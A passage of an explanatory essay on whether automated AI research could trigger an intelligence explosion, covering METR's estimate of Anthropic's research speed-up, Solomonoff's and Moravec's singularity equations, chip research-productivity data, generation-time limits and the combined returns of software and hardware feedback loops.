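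The choice of scale matters here, as it does with chess ratings. Naam quotes a rule of thumb from Epoch, the organisation behind the original index, that five more points correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon. A steady rise in points therefore means exponential growth in the horizon. If the rule also holds for Anthropic's version, a doubled rate of gain in points means the horizon doubles in half the time, which is the kind of acceleration that matters for a runaway, at least over one year.

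The result depends on the choice of data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

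METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure in informal polls, saying the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. The compute bottleneck is one possible reason for the difference. If the σ in the earlier table were 0.5, 12 times as much labour would make research only 1.8 times as fast.

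METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to scale up its training runs faster. But those runs were still growing, so the estimate doesn't measure progress on fixed hardware. If growing computing power had supplied half of the earlier progress and continued to supply the same amount, software progress would have had to speed up almost threefold to raise total progress by a factor of 1.9. More chips for experiments may also have contributed. According to Dean Ball's essay *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), some sceptics pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power seemed to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

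### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR was free to publish its main conclusions. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

METR reported that it had seen no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It added that its understanding of possible obstacles had changed several times during the work and that it wasn't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR saw evidence that labour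 was replacing computing power, or only that Anthropic had enough of both for another year.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other companies how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but it means the company with the best evidence about an intelligence explosion also has the strongest reasons to keep that evidence private.

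Anthropic's public account had been more cautious. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

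### Whether the measurements conflict

METR's doubling of pace is compatible with Naam's claim that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak. METR compared the speed of progress before and after AI began to help much, while Naam asked whether progress would keep itself going without more people or chips. Better tools for researchers can double a company's pace even if *r* is far below 1, but the gain would then fade as ideas got harder to find.

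Staff told METR that research advanced mainly through people using AI, with few fully autonomous contributions. This fits Naam's point that the models still need skilled people to direct them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

Naam reads OpenAI's results as showing little improvement on real research tasks over seven months. Anthropic's benchmark scores, however, rose almost twice as fast as before. This contrast could come from differences between the companies or between benchmarks and real research. If benchmark scores overstate progress on real research, METR's estimate and Tadepalli's capability returns are both too high, since his calculation also relies on benchmark tasks.

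Even if the estimate of 1.9 is correct, it is consistent with very different values of *r*. Suppose Anthropic stopped adding chips and researchers and AI did all the remaining work. If *r* were 1.4 and experiments were not a constraint, each doubling of software efficiency would take less time than the last. With the same *r* but a σ of 0.5, a shortage of chips would soon limit what the extra AI researchers could do, and each doubling would take longer than the one before.

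## AI that speeds up the hardware it runs on

A shortage of chips is less of an obstacle if AI can improve the chips too. Suppose human engineers double computing speed every two years, and then AI researchers who initially think at human speed take over their work. The AIs run on the chips they design, so after the first doubling they think twice as fast and need a year for the second. The third doubling takes six months and the fourth takes three. However many doublings there are, they take no more than four years in total.

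The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument on a mailing list in the 1990s. Robin Hanson's reply, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (1996), objected that computer power is not the same as intelligence. That is true, but the AIs don't have to become more intelligent for the argument to work, as long as they keep doing chip research as well as people do, at an increasing speed. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), Yudkowsky called the argument an illustration of positive feedback rather than defending it as a forecast, and said that nothing justified assuming the doublings would continue forever.

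### Solomonoff's equations

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* credits the four-year series to Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers. His own model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is more detailed and usually slower. He assumed that computation per dollar doubled every four years, and that someone kept spending a fixed sum each year on machines that could do computer science. His two equations are:

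yearly increase in *c* = *R* × *x*

growth rate of *x* = 0.173 × *c*

Here *c* is the size of the research community, human and artificial, and *x* is computation per dollar. Both start at 1. *R* is annual spending, scaled so that at the starting price *R* = 1 buys machines equal to the whole human community each year. The constant 0.173 makes *x* double every four years while *c* is 1. When *c* reaches 2, the doubling time falls to two years.

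Both quantities become infinite at a finite date for any positive *R*. Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.6 years if *R* is 1, about 11 years if *R* is 0.1, and 21.5 years if *R* is 0.01. Spending a hundred times less makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices account for most of the machines.

He estimated that at most several thousand people advance computer science. He assumed that 10,000 machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, would match them, and guessed that these would cost $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to an *R* of 0.1. But he took the infinity to mean that the equations break down, and predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

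Even that prediction depends on the last few weeks of the model. With *R* at 0.1, the community is still less than ten times its original size 14 months before the infinite date. It reaches a hundred times only about six weeks before, by which time computation per dollar has risen about 8,700-fold. If chip progress faltered a year before the infinite date, most of the predicted growth would never happen. Solomonoff knew that the steady fall in the price of computation was the critical assumption. That fall had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that he was taking those further in the future on faith.

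His equations also assume that each doubling takes the same amount of research. In an afterthought to the paper, he suggested that a machine with *n* times the capacity would do far more than *n* times as much science, because its parts can share ideas much faster than people can. That would put λ above 1 in the research equation and speed up the loop, but chips could still get harder to improve.

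### Moravec's equations

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec tested how much the result depends on such assumptions. He first assumed that each equal addition to the world's knowledge, *W*, multiplies computing speed, *V*, by the same factor. For example, a sorting algorithm that halves the work multiplies the gain from a circuit that packs in twice as many components. If a fixed number of people add to *W* at a steady rate, *V* grows exponentially, as in Moore's Law. If computers do the research and *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*, then *V* becomes infinite in a finite time.

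In the version he considered most realistic, people keep working at their old pace and computers add to what they do. If human work alone would double computing speed every two years, computers contribute only about 3% as much research as people do ten years before the singularity, a third as much four years before it, and the same amount two years before it. For a long time, progress would look like ordinary Moore's Law.

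Moravec thought his first assumption was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He then tried weaker assumptions. If *V* is proportional to *W*, growth is exponential. If *V* is proportional to *W*², perhaps because both the speed of each computer and the number of computers rise in proportion to knowledge, growth again reaches a singularity. He was surprised to find that the threshold for a singularity lay somewhere between these two cases.

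Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) locates the threshold more precisely. If *W* grows in proportion to a power of itself, any exponent above 1 produces a singularity. The growth models have the same threshold. If *W* is cumulative research and *V* is *W* to the power *r*, the singularity appears when *r* exceeds 1.

An exponent barely above 1 makes little practical difference, though. With an exponent of 1.01, the singularity arrives after 100 units of time, where one unit is the time in which ordinary exponential growth multiplies *W* by 2.7. By then, ordinary exponential growth would have multiplied *W* by more than 10⁴³, and either process would have hit physical limits long before.

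The threshold can also be stated in generations of machines. Suppose each generation takes two years of research at the first machines' speed. If the second generation is twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast, and so on, the rounds of research take two years, one year, eight months and six months. Their total length grows without limit as more rounds are added. About 82 rounds fit into the first ten years, and speed grows exponentially. If the *n*th generation is instead *n*² times as fast as the first, infinitely many rounds fit into about 3.3 years.

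Moravec found that the dividing line lies only slightly above *n*, at about *n* × log *n* × log log *n* and so on. Speeds that double with each generation grow much faster than this. So if every generation takes the same amount of research, a singularity doesn't require Moore's Law to be exponential per generation.

That condition is the weak point. Robin Hanson's *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999) quotes Hal Finney's objection that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power. Finney expected diminishing returns, as well as losses from coordinating more and more computers and people.

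### Engineers who think at a constant speed

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recalled a conversation about Moore's Law with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had a chart on which a $1,000 computer matched first one human brain, then a thousand and then a billion, all on the same Moore's Law trend. Yudkowsky asked why the trend would stay the same once there were minds with a billion times as much computing power as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that Moore's Law would keep going because of those minds.

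Yudkowsky thought this had the causes backwards. He argued that chips improve because engineers work on them, so the doubling time should depend on how fast the engineers think. In the historical record, the engineers were humans, whose brains ran at a constant speed while chips became millions of times better. If the engineers ran on the chips, a doubling time of 18 months would shrink to 9, then 4.5, and so on, and the series would end after 36 months.

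He claimed only that the new Moore's Law would be much faster than the old one, and he didn't believe those exact figures. To show why it would be faster, he imagined minds that run a million times as fast as people and do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. If each generation of chips still took them 18 months, they would spend 1.5 million years of thinking time on it.

They might still have to wait for factories and experiments, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. In the example, thinking would no longer be the slow part, but how much faster the whole process would become depends on the other steps.

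Hanson favoured trusting the measured curve over a theory about its causes. This approach, known as the outside view, predicts a new case from the record of similar ones, but people disagree about which cases are similar. Kurzweil extrapolated Moore's Law, while Hanson used past economic transitions, such as the start of farming and industry, and predicted an economy that doubles every week to month. Yudkowsky argued that the outside view works best when the new case closely resembles the old ones. Here the speed of the researchers would change for the first time, so we can't predict progress from the old curve without estimating how hard the chips were to improve.

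Faster tools, as in Naam's example of Intel, are weaker evidence about AI that speeds up its own hardware than faster researchers would be. The essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* considers a case in which Intel's engineers have to work with computers from 1998, and rejects the idea that their progress would fall all the way back to the 1998 level.

Yudkowsky also made the stronger claim that any smooth rise in difficulty steep enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers could never have achieved exponential progress. His claim would be right if the number of engineers had stayed constant. But if research effort grows exponentially, chips can improve exponentially under any power law of difficulty, including one with *r* below 1. Yudkowsky knew that Intel's research effort had grown exponentially and noted that its chips had improved faster still, so whether his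 argument works depends on how much faster they improved.

### The rising cost of a doubling

The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Charles Jones also introduced the research equation.

Their 2017 working paper of the same title describes the method. They added up research spending at 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they estimated the relevant spending from the share of patents that concerned semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of male college graduates. The result is an "effective number of researchers", the number of people the money could have hired, although companies also spent some of it on equipment and materials.

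The number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues assumed that transistor counts kept doubling every two years over the same period, a growth rate of 35% a year. They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, so it fell 18-fold, or about 6.8% a year.

Whether a runaway is possible depends on how much chips improved relative to the growth in research effort, so the fall in productivity doesn't settle the question. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled 21.5 times in those 43 years, while the 18-fold rise in effort amounts to 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an *r* for hardware of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If the same growth in effort had improved chips by only 2% a year, *r* would have been about 0.3.

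In the same figures, an 18-fold rise in research over 43 years is about 14% every two years, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. AI researchers whose speed doubles each time can do that extra work in 57% of the time the previous doubling took. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.14 years, 0.65 years, 0.37 years and so on, and the whole series takes about 4.7 years instead of 4.

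So diminishing returns of the size seen in chip research hardly delay the singularity in this model. Other ways of counting research spending give the same answer:

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Extra research per doubling | *r* | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the share related to semiconductors, judged by patents | 8-fold | 10% | 7.2 | 4.5 years |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 14% | 5.2 | 4.7 years |
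| All research at chip companies, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 16% | 4.6 | 4.8 years |
| Intel and AMD only | 352-fold | 31% | 2.5 | 5.8 years |

The last row almost certainly exaggerates the rise in difficulty. Intel had just 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so much of its later growth came from taking over a larger share of the work. Even so, *r* is well above 1. For *r* to be 1, research effort would have had to grow as fast as transistor counts, by a factor of about 3 million.

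Yudkowsky's stronger claim is therefore wrong in general, because a difficulty curve that prevents a runaway would fit the exponential record if effort had grown fast enough. Effort didn't grow that fast, so the claim is roughly right about the chips people have made.

### Reasons the hardware r may be too high

Bloom and colleagues were testing whether research productivity had fallen, and some errors could inflate *r* without threatening that conclusion. For example, they mention that progress in other fields, such as materials science, may help chip research. If so, chip researchers would look more productive than they were, and the true decline would be even steeper. AIs working only on chips also could not expect an *r* of 5, because people outside the industry would have contributed part of the past progress.

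Better computers cause a similar problem. Chip designers in 2014 had far more computing power than those in 1971, but the effective number of researchers includes only what companies spent on that computing power. If we counted their better computers as extra effort, effort would have risen more than 18-fold and *r* would be lower.

Transistor count may also be the wrong measure of output. The loop depends on chips that make AI researchers think faster, and Yudkowsky noted that the steady rise in the speed of individual processors broke down in 2004. If useful speed had doubled only once for every two doublings in transistor count, *r* would be about 2.6. The first doubling would then take four years and the whole series about 12, so progress would be slower but would still reach a singularity.

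The assumption that nobody duplicates work (λ = 1) affects the timing more than the threshold. For any λ, the ratio of the two growth rates is λ/β, which is *r*. But if λ were 0.75, doubling research labour would make progress only 1.7 times as fast, and the series would take about 5.8 years instead of 4.7. Faster chips may avoid much of this loss, because they speed up each researcher instead of adding more researchers.

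None of these corrections alone obviously brings *r* below 1, but several together might. A larger concern is that the estimate covers 1971 to 2014, and chips may become harder to improve as they approach physical limits.

All the calculations so far also assume that AI can do everything the industry's research budget paid for, and do it faster whenever chips get faster. Some of that money bought equipment and test chips. Faster chips would let AI plan experiments sooner, but they wouldn't speed up the chemical reactions on a silicon wafer.

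### Generation time

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, addresses this problem using the generation time, which is how long one full round of the improvement loop takes. The term comes from fields such as biology, where it can mean parents' average age when their children are born. For chips, a round starts when AIs begin work on a better chip and ends when they start running on it.

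Equations such as Solomonoff's describe improvement as continuous, with each gain immediately helping to produce the next, but real feedback comes in steps. If a microphone is 30 metres from the speaker it feeds, the volume rises about every tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. A continuous equation works well for steps that short, but not for steps as long as a generation of chips.

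Whether growth is continuous or happens in steps can determine whether there is a singularity. If capability *A* starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of *A*², it becomes infinite after one unit of time. If *A* instead increases by *A*² once per unit, it goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but *A* is finite after every step.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves a general rule for loops that advance in rounds. Let *T*ₙ be the length of the *n*th round and Δ*A*ₙ the gain it brings. Capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if:

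- the sum of all the *T*ₙ is finite, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time
- the sum of all the Δ*A*ₙ is infinite, so that capability has no ceiling

Without the first condition, only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, and without the second, capability has a ceiling. If both hold, all the rounds finish by some date, and capability passes every finite level before then.

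Neither condition can make up for the other. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A*, capability soon becomes too large to write out in digits, but it never becomes infinite, because the rounds don't get shorter fast enough.

The hardware series with *r* at about 5 meets both conditions. Each round takes 57% as long as the one before, so the rounds add up to 4.7 years, and each doubles chip speed. The singularity therefore comes from assuming that a round can become arbitrarily short, not from treating progress as continuous.

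Doubling time can't replace generation time in this test. Suppose annual rounds multiply capability by 2, then 4, then 16, then 256. The average doubling time within each round falls from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1.5, and approaches zero. But each round still takes a year, so there is no singularity. Continuous equations with a fixed delay give the same result, so the result doesn't depend on dividing progress into discrete steps.

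### A floor of six months

Suppose each round of chip improvement takes at least six months, however fast the AIs think, because they have to make and test physical chips. Each round still doubles speed and takes 14% more research than the last. The first three rounds take 2 years, 1.14 years and 0.65 years, as before. The fourth would take 0.37 years without the six-month minimum, so it and every later round take six months.

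| Doublings in chip speed | Speed | Historical pace with people | AI with no floor | AI with a six-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 8 | 6 years | 3.8 years | 3.8 years |
| 5 | 32 | 10 years | 4.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 years | 4.7 years | 7.3 years |
| 20 | about 1 million | 40 years | 4.7 years | 12.3 years |

Growth accelerates for almost four years and then becomes exponential, with chip speed quadrupling every year. This is no longer a runaway, because the growth rate has stopped rising, but speed still doubles four times as often as under Moore's Law. Ten years after the AIs took over, chips would be about 33,000 times faster, compared with 32 times under Moore's Law.

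From the fourth round on, the floor on round length determines the growth rate, and *r* has no effect on it as long as *r* stays above 1. Research would take only about five days of the six-month tenth round, and the AIs would spend the rest waiting. With a one-year floor, speed would eventually double every year. With a two-year floor, AI would not speed up Moore's Law at all, even with an *r* of 5. The shortest possible round could therefore matter more than the exact value of *r* for a forecast of the next decade or two.

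This case assumes that a round can never bring more than one doubling. If the AIs could use the waiting time to plan a larger jump, a floor on the length of each round wouldn't be enough to keep growth exponential. Suppose that after the third round they spent all six months of every round on research and put everything they learned into the next chip. Speed would go from 8 to about 20, then 112, then 16,000, then past 100 trillion. Growth would be much faster than exponential, though there would still be no singularity, since each round takes six months.

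The last jump is not a realistic forecast, because a single new chip would have to deliver 33 doublings with no intermediate versions to test. Engineers usually learn what the next chip needs by making the current one, so there is reason to expect a limit on the gain per round as well as on the length of a round.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Chip companies could similarly report how long an improvement in chip-making takes to reach the computers that AI researchers use. A rapid fall in that time would be a warning that growth might accelerate, even before chips themselves improved much faster.

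## When software and hardware improve each other

Better software and faster chips each let the same number of chips do the work of more AI researchers. If those researchers work on both software and chips, a gain in either one speeds up research on the other. Progress can therefore accelerate even if the software and hardware feedback loops would each slow down on their own.

### The joint threshold

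Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software and *H* the computing speed of each chip. With a fixed number of chips and AI doing all the research:

AI research labour = *S* × *H*

If software becomes three times as efficient and chips twice as fast, the same number of chips does the work of six times as many researchers as before.

Now suppose *r* is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for hardware. Research labour is growing by 10% a year, and a constant share of it goes to each field. A technology improves *r* times as fast as the research labour behind it grows, so software improves by 7% a year and chips by 5%. AI labour is the product of the two, so it grows by about 12%. This is faster than the 10% growth in research labour that produced it, so growth speeds up. If only software or only chips improved, AI labour would grow by 7% or 5%, and growth would slow down.

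The same reasoning works for any two values. Growth speeds up if:

*r* for software + *r* for hardware > 1

The research equation gives the same condition. Let *R* be all the research done so far, and let *a* and *b* be the returns parameters for software and hardware. If nobody duplicates work, *S* is *R*^*a* and *H* is *R*^*b*, so AI labour, their product, is *R*^(*a* + *b*). *R* grows at a speed equal to AI labour. Dividing that speed by *R* gives a percentage growth rate proportional to *R*^(*a* + *b* − 1), which rises with *R* only if *a* + *b* exceeds 1. Duplicated work affects the timing but not the condition, because *r* already accounts for it.

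In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) also use this rule. They add the *r* values of all the loops involved and check whether the total is above 1.

The table shows how long successive doublings of AI labour take, if the first takes a year in each case.

| Doubling of AI labour | Software only (*r* = 0.7) | Hardware only (*r* = 0.5) | Both (total 1.2) |
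|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Second | 1.3 years | 2 years | 0.89 years |
| Third | 1.8 years | 4 years | 0.79 years |
| Fifth | 3.3 years | 16 years | 0.63 years |
| Tenth | 14.5 years | 512 years | 0.35 years |

Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, take 6.3 years with both loops and more than 50 years with software alone. A total of 1.2 gives only mild acceleration, with each doubling taking 11% less time than the last, but it still produces a singularity in the equations after about 9.2 years.

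Naam's square law for the difficulty of building minds corresponds to an *r* of 0.5 for software, which rules out a runaway if chips don't improve. If AI also does chip research, a runaway requires only that the hardware *r* exceed 0.5, and past chip research suggests a value of about 5. So a runaway could happen even on a very pessimistic view of software, provided that AI can do most of what chip researchers do.

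### Chips that improve at a fixed rate

The result is different if chips keep improving at the same rate whatever AI does. Suppose they get 3% faster every year and *r* for software is 0.7. Software growth then settles at 7% a year. AI labour grows at the sum of the two rates, 10%, and software grows at 0.7 times that, which is 7%. AI labour grows 3.3 times as fast as chip speed, but its growth rate stays constant, so there is no runaway growth.

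In general, for any software *r* below 1:

growth of AI labour = growth of chip speed ÷ (1 − *r*)

This multiplier is 2 when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when *r* is 0.9. If chip speed doubled every 24 months, AI labour would eventually double every 12 months in the first case and every 2.4 months in the second. When *r* is exactly 1, growth never settles at a steady rate and keeps accelerating as chips improve. The difficulty model with steady hardware progress gave the same results, with *p* equal to 1/*r*.

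Software's growth rate can take years to settle. If automation gives software a fast start, the rate then falls towards 2.3 times the growth rate of chip speed, rather than towards zero. Once the rate is close to that level, each further doubling of chip speed closes about half of the remaining gap if λ is 1.

The same formula applies to the earlier example in which AI designs the chips but each generation takes at least six months, because chips then settle at two doublings a year. With a software *r* of 0.7, AI labour doubles 6.7 times a year, so it grows about a hundredfold annually.

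### Research that more AI labour cannot speed up

The simple sum assumes that AI can replace everything that went into past research, including equipment and test chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill adjust for this by assuming that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research. That reduces their hardware *r* from about 5 to about 3.

With a lower *r*, the same adjustment can determine the outcome. If only 60% of a hardware *r* of 0.5 counts, chips contribute 0.3. Adding 0.7 for software gives exactly 1, so growth would be exponential. If less than 60% counted, growth would slow down.

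The three authors then double their hardware figure from 3 to 6, because faster chips can train more capable models as well as run more copies. They lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements to chips have already been made. They lower it further, by an unspecified amount, because experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, but they still expect a value comfortably above 1.

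The doubling is the weakest of these steps. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), which uses the same research equation for software, says it is unclear how a single measure of software quality should weigh efficiency against capability. The same uncertainty applies to a chip that improves both. But the conclusion holds without the doubling, since the same proportional cut to account for harder improvements would then reduce 3 to 2.

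Treating 60% as a constant is a bigger assumption, because it means each doubling of AI labour speeds up chip research by about half, however few test machines there are. If labour can't replace equipment that easily (σ below 1), the contribution from chips shrinks as AI labour becomes abundant, possibly to almost zero.

The simple sum leaves out that better chips also run the experiments software research needs. In the earlier example where labour and computing power were equally important, a software *r* of 1.2 counted for only 0.6 on fixed chips. If chips contribute 0.3, the sum is 0.9, and the two loops appear to slow down.

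But this total treats computing power for experiments as fixed while chips get faster. Suppose instead that chips improve by 10% a year and the extra speed also goes into experiments:

- Software research effort grows by 10% a year because of the chips, plus half the growth rate of software itself.
- Software settles at 30% a year, since 1.2 × (10% + 15%) = 30%.
- AI labour grows by 10% + 30% = 40% a year.
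- Chips improve by 0.3 × 40% = 12% a year, which is more than the 10% assumed at the start.

With this correction, the loops speed up, but whether the correction is right depends on which experiments researchers need. If experiments have to grow along with the company's main models, faster chips don't allow more of them, and 0.9 is the better figure to use. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes there is a good chance that a shortage of computing power won't slow a software explosion until its late stages. If so, better chips might arrive before the shortage becomes serious.

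Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a problem for both loops. Estimates of *r* come from periods when research effort grew fairly slowly, so people had time to find ways of dividing the work. If automation makes research effort grow extremely fast, the difficulty of dividing it up may become the main constraint.

The sum also does not account for timing. AI researchers can use a better algorithm long before they can use a better chip, even if work on both began on the same day. With values of 0.7 and 0.5, progress might slow down at first, while software improves almost alone, and speed up once the new chips arrive. Someone who measured only the first phase could wrongly conclude that there would be no explosion.

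### Feedback between research sectors

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study a whole economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. As in Jones's theory, ideas get harder to find. Automation can offset this through a technological loop, in which sectors help each other's research, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes super-exponential if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

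A simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress reaches a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5% automated.

The simple sum gives some idea of why 5% automation could matter, though it isn't the paper's calibration. If the hardware *r* is about 5 and a twentieth of it counts, chips contribute 0.25, so software needs an *r* of only 0.75 instead of 1. A small share of automation can make this much difference because returns to chip research have been so high.

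The economic loop can be added in the same way. Suppose each doubling of AI labour brings in enough money for a company to own 15% more chips, which is a fifth of a doubling and so adds 0.2 to the total. If software contributes 0.6 and better chips 0.3, the total rises from 0.9 to 1.1, and growth speeds up. This loop adds more chips rather than better ones, so it works only as long as factories can supply them.

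The six-year figure applies only within the model, and the singularity could not happen if chip generations had a minimum length. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the model measures AI's efficiency rather than its intelligence.

They report that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. That is a demanding condition, because the tasks left to people may be the hardest to automate. No one has settled the question with data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists as future work both extending its model to include separate software, hardware and data sectors and estimating whether growth sustains itself once economic feedback is included.

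### Three types of intelligence explosion

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill add a third loop, in which AI and robots build more chips. They distinguish a software explosion, an "AI-technology" explosion that also needs better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion that needs more chip production as well. The table gives their rough probabilities that progress would accelerate once AI does all the work, if regulation and other human decisions don't slow it down.

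| Type of explosion | Loop it adds | *r* of that loop | Chance that loop accelerates alone | Chance all loops so far accelerate together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | software | around 1 | 50% | 50% |
| AI-technology | chip technology | comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Full-stack | chip production | robustly above 1 | 80% | 90% |

These probabilities are judgements, and the three authors call their work a rough research note. If the first two outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one loop accelerates alone would be 82.5%, and the two loops could also pass the threshold together when neither does alone. The authors' 75% is lower because they think the loops tend to succeed or fail together. Both chip loops are weaker if extra computing power doesn't make AI more intelligent, and all three loops are weaker if extra intelligence doesn't help much with research.

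The case for chip production relies less on new ideas than the other two cases do. If twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chip factories, output keeps pace with inputs, and any improvement in robot technology pushes *r* above 1. Scarce raw materials could push it below 1, although innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. Trammell and Korinek also find a stronger case for production in their review of the economics of AI that can do essentially all work. They find that automating production would dramatically raise economic growth even without automated research, whereas automating research alone might not.

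Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite world population as a precedent for accelerating growth. The population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. More people could farm more land and also think of better ways to farm, so output more than doubled when population did. Population growth has since slowed because people, though richer than ever, no longer turn extra output into more children. An AI company could likewise stop the feedback loop by spending its gains on something other than AI research.

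The feedback loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest to start. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that loops other than algorithmic improvement might take five to twenty years instead of a few months.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the same authors, estimates that physical limits leave room for effective compute to grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Even if it grew a hundredfold a year, as in the example with six-month chip generations, reaching those limits would take 10 to 15 years. Growth would probably stop accelerating well before then, as *r* fell below 1.

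### Late software and plentiful chips

Hardware progress also affects how an explosion begins, because it determines how many chips are available when AI first becomes able to do the research. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) start from an argument they attribute to Moravec, Solomonoff, Vinge and others. The argument is that cheap computers will match the human brain within decades, the software for human-level AI will follow within about twenty years, and so such AI will probably exist before 2060.

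Critics usually attack the second step, since having powerful computers doesn't mean knowing how to program a mind. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the argument, takes this objection seriously. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. Perhaps progress depends on rare insights that have to come one after another.

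But if the critics are right, the explosion may be more sudden when it comes. If hardware is the main obstacle, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its developers can afford, with little left for extra copies, and the explosion will at first go no faster than hardware improves. If software is the main obstacle, chips will keep improving until it is overcome. At one doubling every two years, a twenty-year delay would let a project run about 1,000 copies of an AI instead of one. Sandberg calls this surplus a hardware overhang. He concludes that an explosion could be early and gradual or late and sharp, but that a late and gradual one is hard to argue for.

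An overhang doesn't change the threshold, though. If *r* is below 1 for software and chips combined, a thousand copies would produce a burst of progress that later slows down.

The argument is weaker if software is late because research is hard to divide, since dividing it among a thousand copies of an AI will be just as hard. Sandberg doubts, for example, that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working for ten. The overhang would help more if developers used it to run a few AIs very fast. Salamon (2011) argues that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run the first human-level AIs at far more than human speed. Late software would also be some evidence that software is hard to improve, and therefore that its *r* is low.

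The early case may be less gradual than Sandberg suggests. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. A company that spends all it can afford on training the first human-level AI can therefore run many copies on the same computers as soon as training ends, even if software was never the bottleneck.

Sandberg considered whether to slow Moore's Law deliberately in order to limit the overhang, but doubted that anyone would want to.

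## How much of chip design AI does today

The hardware loops in these models work only if AI does the research that makes chips faster. In 2026 AI helps design chips, including some that run AI models, but it has contributed much less to the processes for manufacturing them.

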